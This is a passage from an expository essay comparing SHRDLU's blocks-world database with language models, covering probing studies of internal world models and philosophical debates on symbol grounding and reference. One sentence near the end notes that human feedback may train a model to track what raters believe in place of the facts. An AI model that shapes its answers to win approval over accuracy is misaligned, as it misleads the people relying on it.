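A low probe score can also mean that researchers are looking for a fact in the wrong form, as they did with the black and white discs. But Tang and colleagues have further evidence from the way the models handle removals. When SHRDLU takes a block out of the box, it deletes the statement that the box contains that block. CodeLlama seems to mark the object itself as removed, which makes it a less likely answer for every box. In the original task this causes no trouble, because there is only one object of each kind. It should cause mistakes in other situations, so the researchers tested three of them. The figures show how often the models wrongly left out the object:

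| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text says to remove the pill from Box 0, then asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| The text says to remove the peach from Box 1 and put it in Box 0, then asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

The case of the hat may not be a mistake, since a person might assume that the speaker meant Box 3 and got the number wrong. That explanation doesn't apply to the other two cases. The larger model almost never lost track of the peach, but it still lost track of the second pill in more than a quarter of cases.

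When the researchers erased the mark from the activations, the missing hat or pill came back in 59 to 74 per cent of the failed cases. This worked less well for the peach, where the model also has to account for the order of events.

This study is also a good example of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use. Probes could detect that an object had been removed by reading the activations for the object's name, and could do so more accurately from those for the box number. Erasing the mark of removal at the object's name changed the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model had information about which box the object had left, but apparently relied on the cruder mark at the object's name.

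The information at the box number also faded as the text got longer. Tang and colleagues suggest this is one reason written-out reasoning helps, since it breaks a long series of changes into shorter ones.

A model may also form a representation of a situation but fail to use it because nothing in the prompt shows that it is needed. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studies this with lists of fruit names, each following a random path through a hidden layout of neighbouring places. The model then has to use the layout for a different task, such as moving two steps in one direction. The paper reports that a few worked examples lead models to use their internal representation of the layout.

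There seems to be no comparable study of the strongest models of 2026, and outside researchers cannot examine the activations of those whose weights are private. These models also often write out their reasoning, so they may keep much of their record of the situation in the text. The results for Llama are therefore evidence about what large transformers learn to do in a single pass, not about the best that current systems can do.

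### Good predictions from a bad map

Other experiments show that a neural network can predict very well without a coherent model of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the predicted turns were possible, and the models usually found the shortest route between two places. A probe even seemed able to read the taxi's current location.

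The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied. It looked very little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others passed over their neighbours. Because of this incoherence, the models' route-finding broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours.

A variation on Connect 4 shows how a poor model can still produce good predictions. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the position and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Predicting legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the position.

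Vafa, Chen and colleagues propose looking further ahead. Sequences that lead to the same situation should allow the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different situations should eventually allow different ones. For instance, moving the red block to the table and then the blue one into the box usually has the same result as making those moves in the reverse order, so a model should treat the two descriptions alike from then on.

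The Othello network trained on random games passes this kind of test. One trained on championship games fails, although about 95 per cent of its top predictions are legal moves. Whether a network learns a coherent model seems to depend partly on its training data. Championship games leave out most of the unusual positions in which an incorrect model of the board would lead to a wrong prediction.

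In a later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what networks carry over to new tasks. They invented a simple task by giving each state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and looked at the labels it gave to new ones. Two probabilities summarise the result:

respect for states = P(same label | same state)

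distinction between states = P(different labels | different states)

A network that gives everything the same label scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so a good model needs to do well on both. The Othello networks tended to treat two boards as alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places.

In the same study, researchers trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen in training. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one part of the data to another. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why this happened, notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

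The taxi example is more relevant than the planet example to a comparison with SHRDLU. One can know where every planet will be without knowing what keeps it in orbit, and SHRDLU had no law of gravity either, since nothing on its table could fall. But unlike SHRDLU, which had a correct map of its table, the taxi models had no correct map of the streets.

These were also small networks, each trained on only one kind of sequence, so they do not show that a large language model's internal model of a blocks world is incoherent. For the same reason, the Othello network does not show that language models have good internal models. The taxi experiment does weaken the inference from fluent, sensible output to a model of the world, because the taxi models' directions looked excellent but got worse when a road was closed.

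### A partial record and a complete one

SHRDLU uses one record for everything. If the database lists the blue pyramid as in the box, the program uses that entry to describe the box, interpret "the blue pyramid on the block", and plan how to pick the pyramid up. A language model that gathers information separately for each question may not answer consistently. It might correctly say that the pill has left Box 0 and then omit the pill in Box 3.

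Working things out on demand is not a fault in itself. SHRDLU computed whether one block was behind another only when it needed to know, and it worked out past positions from a list of movements. A language model with the whole conversation in its context window also has a list of the moves, and could in principle work out any position from it. The weakness Tang and colleagues found was that their models' method ignored which box an object had been in.

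We also don't require completeness of people. If following a story required a complete and accurate record, many people would fail to follow quite simple ones. In Drożdż and Heilbron's experiment, people had up to 40 seconds to read a story and could not look back at it. They recalled an object's location correctly 87 per cent of the time when one object stayed in one place, but only 65 per cent of the time when three objects moved among three places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect throughout.

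If a language model holds only a partial model of the situation, its success on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how it will do on unusual ones. A language model that marks objects as removed will do well on any test with one object of each kind, however many questions the test contains. SHRDLU's table has three pyramids, and its database gives each one its own symbol, so taking one out of the box could never make another disappear.

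## Whether modelling a world is enough for words to have meaning

SHRDLU's record of its table was complete, and it could hardly have been wrong, because there was no table apart from the record. If someone had edited the entry for B1's position, the block would have been somewhere else. Two entries could contradict each other, but no entry could be false in the way that "the milk is in the fridge" is false after somebody has finished the milk.

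SHRDLU had a world model, but a correspondence between internal states and a domain does not by itself make words true or false of anything. For example, a tree's rings correspond to the years of its life, but if the tree grows no ring in a bad summer, the missing ring is not a false statement about its age.

Philosophers raised this problem for programs like SHRDLU in the 1970s, and they now raise it in much the same terms for language models.

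### Programs that could be about anything

Winograd proposed that a sentence means the procedure it activates in the hearer. Jerry Fodor attacked this idea in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett wrote in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991) that the paper's target was AI in general and procedural semantics in particular.

Fodor objected that translating "a red cube" into PLANNER explains the phrase only to someone who already knows what the PLANNER symbols mean. The computer then translates PLANNER into machine code, which consists of elementary operations on numbers and contains no term for cubes. Fodor pointed out that a program simulating the Six-Day War and a program playing chess might translate into the same machine code. The computer would go through the same steps in both cases, so the steps alone could not make one run about tanks and the other about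 bishops.

In *On primitives, prototypes, and other semantic anomalies*, Winograd agreed with Fodor that a system can use language well without giving us a theory of how words relate to the world. Someone who builds a program that holds conversations has only created "another class of objects for which such a theory is needed". Winograd also thought technical progress did not seem to depend on settling the matter, and the history of language models supports this view.

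In 1980 Fodor discussed SHRDLU, which processes sentences about blocks and a hand that don't exist. He described the program as a mere computer dreaming that it is a robot, and concluded that all its beliefs are false.

That conclusion assumes that an entry like (SUPPORT B1 B2) is about real blocks. The entry could instead be about simulated blocks, and then it would be true. But the simulated blocks consist of entries like this one, so the entry would be about little more than itself and related entries. Or SHRDLU's blocks could be like the pieces in a game of make-believe, where a box is a castle because the players treat it as one. This fits the way people talked to SHRDLU, but the meaning would then come from the people.

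### Swapping red and blue

Renaming the symbol RED inside SHRDLU would change nothing that a user could see. Suppose a programmer goes further and swaps RED and BLUE throughout the database, the dictionary and the replies. The small cube B1, which was labelled RED, is now labelled BLUE. If the user types "blue", the program searches for that label and finds B1, and if asked B1's colour, it prints BLUE. B1 is still in the same place, and the hand reaches it with the same movements.

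Whether the program is now making a mistake depends on the screen. SHRDLU's original display drew everything in a single colour, and a colour picture of the scene came later, from the University of Utah. With a colour screen, it matters where the screen gets its colours:

| Screen | What the user sees after the swap |
|---|---|
| One colour, as in 1970 | the outline of a cube that the program calls blue |
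| Colours taken from the database | a blue cube that the program calls blue |
| Colours stored separately for each object | a red cube that the program calls blue |

Calling the red cube blue is the only mistake here. The user notices it because they can see the cube's colour on the screen and know what "blue" means in English. SHRDLU cannot notice it, because it receives no input from the screen. The symbol RED is therefore tied to redness by a screen that shows red and a person who can see it and knows English. Without them, RED and BLUE would be distinct labels with no connection to any particular colour.

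Swapping RED and BLUE is easy because the program uses them in the same way, but it uses SUPPORT differently from other symbols. If a programmer exchanged the SUPPORT and CONTAIN entries in the database without changing the procedures, the program would look in the wrong entries when clearing a block, and the hand would try to lift a cube with a pyramid still on it.

The program's structure constrains the meaning of SUPPORT more than that of RED, but it doesn't establish that SUPPORT is about blocks. The rule that one must clear a block before moving it would also fit software, where one must remove the programs that depend on a component before removing the component. SHRDLU's coordinates rule out many such readings, but they are only numbers, and Fodor would ask what makes them represent distances.

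### A room and a dictionary

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. His main example was Schank's program for understanding stories. When told that a man stormed out of a restaurant after his hamburger arrived burnt, the program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger. Searle added that the same arguments would apply to SHRDLU and ELIZA. Those two programs work very differently, but the difference does not matter to his case.

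Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is easy to adapt to SHRDLU. A person who reads no Chinese sits in a room with a Chinese-language version of Winograd's program, with its rules written in English in a book and its database on cards. When a slip of paper with Chinese symbols comes in, the person follows the rules, searches the cards, crosses out one entry, writes another and passes out the symbols for "OK". To the user outside, it looks as if someone has understood a request, but the person inside does not know that the symbols are about blocks.

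Searle concludes that programs have "only a syntax but no semantics", where syntax means rules for handling symbols by their shape. He argues that any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write and use the program. The colour swap suggests the same conclusion.

The usual reply is that the person is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and the cards and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still understand no Chinese.

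This is too quick, because the person's own ignorance doesn't settle whether something in them understands. The person who had memorised everything would answer correctly if asked in Chinese what is in the box, but would have no idea if asked in English. Something in them evidently keeps track of the blocks, though they can't draw on it. Searle also answers that the part of a person that handles English has the information that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which squiggle follows which. But if that information is what's missing, it might be possible to supply it.

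The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his example of someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never reaches anything the symbols stand for.

SHRDLU defines English words using more than other English words. Its definition of "cube" uses EQUIDIMENSIONAL, which compares three numbers. But those numbers are not measurements of anything, so the definition doesn't connect the word to a physical cube.

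Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors, and learn which features of those patterns distinguish one kind of object from another. It could then combine the symbols for these kinds to form new ones. For example, a system that could recognise horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse". SHRDLU also learned "steeple" from a description, but it could not recognise a cube or a pyramid by sight.

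### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, or things people may want to get across, and M contains the pairs that go together. For example, "Could you open the window?" goes with wanting someone to open the window. Understanding an expression means finding the intent behind it. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller call what it receives form, meaning the marks or sounds. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their conclusion as a claim about what such models can ever do, since more text will not help if nobody can learn meaning from form alone.

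In a world where red and blue had changed places in everything, from blood to the sky, and the words "red" and "blue" had exchanged meanings too, people would still write that blood is red and the sky is blue. A reader who had only the books could not tell whether they came from that world or ours.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It might manage small talk, but Bender and Koller expected it to fail if the islander asked how to build a coconut catapult or how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it had never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

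This has not held up as a prediction about performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, suggests that the octopus only needed more text of the right kind, and that it would eventually give good advice if it could also listen to two islanders who talked only about fighting bears with sticks. He also cites the point that most people know nothing about fighting bears, yet nobody concludes that they don't understand the word "bear".

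The failed prediction does not refute the claim about meaning, because even if the octopus replies perfectly, one can still ask how its word "coconut" relates to coconuts.

SHRDLU does better than the octopus in one way. When the user asks for a big red block, it arrives at the goal of grasping B6, which is close to what the user wants, and then carries it out. Winograd supplied both the expressions and the goals that go with them, so the objection that SHRDLU had to work out meaning from form does not apply.

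SHRDLU cannot represent intentions that involve anything beyond the table, such as a user's wish to have the block moved to impress a visitor. Its goals are also made of symbols, so Fodor's question applies to them too. And if an expression has meaning only because the speaker wants to communicate something, SHRDLU's "OK" has no meaning of its own, because the program has no wish to reassure anyone.

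### A map of the answers

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate by separating two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of language, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and things. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Language models have no semantics at all. Søgaard puts Searle and Bender and Koller here.
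- They have inferential semantics only. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold this view, and so do Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*.
- They have both kinds, and their words refer because the structure inside the model matches the structure of the world. Søgaard defended this in earlier work.
- They have both kinds, and their words refer because they come from people who used them to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, explore this view.
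- All language models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback have referential semantics as well. Søgaard attributes this to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

Søgaard favours the view that both internal structure and outside history can make words refer. Colour words might get their reference mainly from structure, and names mainly from history.

He also suspects that people who deny that models have any semantics would, if pressed, grant them the inferential kind. Models draw far too many correct inferences from new sentences to have memorised them all. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to call this ability semantics or very sophisticated syntax.

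### Meaning as a role in inference

Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that a word can have meaning without reference. Many meaningful words, such as "however" and "unicorn", do not stand for any object one could point to. They said that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that a language model can learn such roles from text. The philosopher Ned Block defended a theory of this kind in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986).

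The theory works well for "larger". If someone can infer from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" that A is larger than C, and gets every other such inference right, they have little left to learn about the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière think inference may be enough for logical words such as "and", but not for words that stand for things in the world.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked inferential theories too. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks defended these theories in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, partly by pointing to their successes in machine translation. Winograd accepted in the 1970s that a working system is not a theory of what its words are about, and by that standard these successes do not count in the theories' favour.

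*Why machines do not understand* (2023), a response to Søgaard's earlier work, also objects that the relations between words result from people using language about reality, so there can be no inferential semantics without referential semantics. This explains well how the relations arose, but a learner may be able to pick them up without repeating that process, just as children learn from books that polar bears are more dangerous than penguins.

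A language model distinguishes colour words in ways that SHRDLU did not. In SHRDLU, RED and BLUE had identical roles. In English, "red" is associated with blood and embers and is close to "orange", while "blue" is associated with the sky. A model that swapped the two words in its output would contradict much of its training text. But an imaginary world where everything red is blue would produce the same text, so even these roles do not determine which colour "red" stands for.

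In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran an experiment that amounts to a colour swap for language models. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models a few examples that paired words with positions in a simple space, then tested the models on related words that were not in the examples. For directions, the space was a small grid written out as text. A model given examples of "left" in the grid might have to work out "right". For colours, the space was the set of codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue light as three numbers.

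Colour codes are common on the web, so a model could have memorised them. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the spaces, which gave each word a new position but kept the relations between the words the same. For comparison, they also assigned positions at random, which destroyed the relations. The smaller models did poorly, but the largest GPT-3 model could extend the examples to some new words, even in rotated spaces. It did much worse when the positions were random.

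GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how colours and directions relate to one another. But those relations fitted a rotated space as well as the ordinary one, so the model needed the examples to identify which one applied. Although the models are long out of date and many current ones can process images, the experiment still shows that text can supply nearly all the structure of a set of concepts, with a few examples to fix its orientation. One can object that the colour codes were themselves more text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière count the task as one about the world because the right answers depend on how colours really are.

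In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman made the more general objection that it is almost empty to claim the world has a certain structure, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have that structure. Søgaard replies that a language model does not allow arbitrary arrangements, because training fixes the distances between its vectors. Many of the relations are also ones people recognise, such as being near in time or being a kind of another thing.

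Søgaard's best evidence is that researchers can line up the vectors for two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translations. They can also match word vectors with vectors from systems that process images. This would be hard to explain if the vectors reflected only grammar. He calls the result weak referential semantics, because it connects words to another representation of the world and not to the world directly. The match with images is more interesting, because matching English with French only joins two of Harnad's dictionaries.

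### Reference through other people

Mandelkern and Linzen begin by imagining a picnic where some ants happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. At the same moment Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke is mistaken, since Gödel proved this, but the ants are not, because they haven't said anything.

Luke's message can be wrong about Peano only if it refers to him. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and his only real belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel better. Luke still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The view that reference depends on such facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, gave the example of people who cannot tell an elm from a beech. If they point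 at an elm and call it a beech, they say something false, because "beech" means what the experts use it to mean.

Externalism also explains how two words can play the same role in inference but refer to different things, which their roles alone cannot explain. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the stuff in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", but they would have been talking about different substances.

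If this is right, Bender and Koller's octopus received more than form. The signals on the cable had a history that connected them to coconuts, whether or not the octopus could discover it. Language models' training text also has a history that connects it to the things it describes. A person blind from birth can say that a block is red, and be right or wrong, without ever having seen anything red.

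Externalism even gives an answer to the colour swap. Suppose someone swaps "red" and "blue" throughout a model's training text, so that the model writes that blood is blue. Every "blue" in that text was originally somebody's "red", so the model's "blue" arguably refers to red, although nothing in the model's structure would favour that answer.

Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models belong to our speech community as Luke does. Perhaps a speaker must at least intend to use words as the community does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have them, and that appealing to externalism does not avoid the problem. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children, who refer to things without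 a clear idea of what a speech community is.

They also imagine Izzy, who has grown up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes with his brain. If Izzy learned to write sensibly, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. But it gives less support than it seems to the claim that language models' words refer, because Izzy has a human mind, and we readily assume that he means something by "Get me out of here!"

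Søgaard objects that inherited reference is too easy to achieve. A failed model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would have the same historical connection to its training text as a good one. This is a strong objection to using history to explain understanding, but a weaker one to using it to explain reference, since Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

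SHRDLU's words have a history too. Winograd took "pyramid" from English, and the program accepted a definition of "steeple" from its user, much as people accept what experts tell them. So an externalist might allow that "pyramid" in SHRDLU's replies stands for pyramids in general. But THE GREEN PYRAMID is meant to pick out a particular object, and it has no historical connection to one because that pyramid never existed. But if a user describes the real blocks on their desk to a chatbot, "the red block" in its reply can get its reference from the user's message.

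### Meaning from what training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than history. In the theories of representation they draw on, a state inside a system must carry information that the system uses, and must also have the function of carrying that information.

Having a function makes error possible. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a machine at a concert isn't a false statement, because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping it helped past hearts and their owners survive. Similarly, some brain cells have the function of responding to edges in what we see, because natural selection preserved them for doing so. When they respond to an edge that isn't there, as in certain optical illusions, the response is an error.

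A language model's states carry information about the world indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Most of us also know about enriched uranium only through other people. It is harder to show that the states have the function of carrying that information, since training only tested whether the model predicted the next token.

Here Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stages of training. If people choose the more accurate of two answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely, then training preserves internal states because they help the model get facts right. This gives those states a function that involves the world. They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can have this effect by itself in limited domains. Their example is the Othello network, whose record of the board survived training because it helped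 to predict legal moves. Søgaard's account of their position is therefore no longer quite accurate, since they do not restrict reference to chatbots.

Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training, which is not what makes the models impressive, should determine whether their words mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, and that quite simple organisms have states that represent things.

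Søgaard makes a related argument. Suppose a model is already so good that the later training leaves every weight unchanged. The original model and the resulting chatbot would then be identical, yet only the chatbot's words would refer. Søgaard calls it absurd that, once people started copying both files, some of these identical copies would have meaning and others would not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something very similar. They say that a model which got its weights by pure chance would represent nothing, even if it matched a trained model exactly. Money depends on origin in the same way, since a forged banknote may be physically identical to a real one and still not be money. It would be much stranger if understanding depended on origin, because we expect understanding to make a difference to what a system can do. But Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models understand.

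A more practical worry is that the people who judge the answers often can't check the facts and may prefer a false answer that sounds right. Training then selects whatever wins their approval, so the model's states may acquire the function of tracking what people believe. A simulator could avoid this problem for the positions of blocks by rewarding correct answers, but the simulated blocks would exist only as entries in a record, as SHRDLU's did.

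SHRDLU's entries could get their functions from design, as a clock does, without any training. Winograd meant the AT entry for B1 to give B1's position. But there is no block for the entry to carry information about.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

Gubelmann thinks that most of this debate rests on a mistake. He argues that the grounding problem came from a theory of the human mind in which we think by manipulating unconscious symbols in a "language of thought". If such symbols exist, we have to explain what connects them to the world. English words don't need this kind of explanation, because a community uses them according to shared norms. There are correct and incorrect ways to use "This is a dog" but not "tkr br drkg", so only the first has a meaning.

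In his view, a language model has no inner symbols that would need grounding. It is a statistical network that picks up the norms of English from the patterns they leave in text. This would explain why models kept succeeding at tasks that critics had thought impossible without grounding.

The argument does not exempt SHRDLU, which has the kind of inner symbols Gubelmann has in mind, so the problem arises in its original form for SHRDLU's symbols RED and SUPPORT.

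Gubelmann's argument may not excuse language models from the grounding problem for long either, because the better they reason, the harder it becomes to say that they contain nothing that needs grounding. He says that we would need a reason to believe a network contains symbols, and that the traditional reason is the ability to combine ideas systematically and without limit. In 2024 he saw no solid evidence that language models could do this. Models that plan hundreds of moves with randomly named blocks come much closer to it, and probes that read a board position from a network have found states that behave in some ways like database entries. Gubelmann acknowledges that such findings could reopen the question.

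His account of words is harder to refute. If meaning is nothing more than correct use, it is a mistake to ask what else connects "red" to redness. But correct use of "red" surely includes calling red things red when one sees them, and a text-only model can take part in that practice only through other people's descriptions. Producing the patterns that result from people following a norm is also different from being bound by the norm. Winograd's argument about promises depends on the same distinction.

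### A camera and an arm

Searle argued that being able to see the block would not be enough for a system to understand language about it. He imagines the person from the Chinese room inside a robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from a television camera and some of the outgoing ones control the robot's arms. The person still shuffles symbols without knowing what they are for. But Searle also observes that anyone who appeals to the robot has conceded that symbols alone are not enough, since the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. If the question is only what connects the word "red" to redness, those relations may be the answer.

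Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body changes how a language model's words are connected to the world only if it affects the model's training. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the robot leaves that connection unchanged.

OpenVLA, from 2024, is a language model adapted to control a robot arm. Its developers added a component that turns camera images into vectors and trained the combination on nearly a million recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs an instruction and camera images with the arm's movements. The model outputs tokens that specify how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it.

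If the colours are swapped so that the model treats "red" as meaning blue, its output for "pick up the red block" directs the arm to the blue one. The recording shows the arm going to the red block, so the training program registers an error and corrects the weights, without anyone having to compare the model's words with a screen. People provided the instructions and guided the robots, but people also teach children their colours. After training, light from the block reaches the camera and changes the activations that guide the arm, whereas SHRDLU's RED had no such path from a colour to an action.

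A sensor alone would be a poor test of meaning. A thermostat has one, and John McCarthy said that thermostats have beliefs, which Searle took as proof that the theory behind the claim was badly wrong. If SHRDLU had a camera and a routine that entered RED whenever it detected red light, the symbol would track a colour, and SHRDLU's record of the table could for the first time be false. But SHRDLU could still only match the symbol. A language model in a robot has also learned from text to connect red with blood, embers and stop signs, and the camera determines which colour these connections concern.

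Cameras help most with words for things people can see and handle. A camera can't detect that the blue pyramid is "mine", or that a squirtgun is a fair trade for a red block. To understand words like "mine" and "fair", a robot relies as much as a text-only model does on inference and on how people use language.

| What meaning is said to require | SHRDLU | Text-only language model | Model trained with a camera and arm |
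|---|---|---|---|
| Causal powers equal to a brain's (Searle) | no | no | no |
| Symbols connected to the senses (Harnad) | no | no | yes, for things it can see |
| Expressions paired with communicative intents (Bender and Koller) | for requests about its own table | no | for simple physical requests |
| A role in inference (Piantadosi and Hill) | substantial for SUPPORT, almost none for RED | substantial for most words | substantial for most words |
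| Reference inherited from a community (Mandelkern and Linzen) | at most for general words such as "pyramid" | yes, if it counts as part of the community | yes, on the same condition |
| States with the function of tracking the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | no, as it has no blocks to track | probably, in some domains | yes, if the robot training changed the model |
| Use that follows a community's norms (Gubelmann) | in a tiny part of English | in most written conversation | in following instructions about what it sees |
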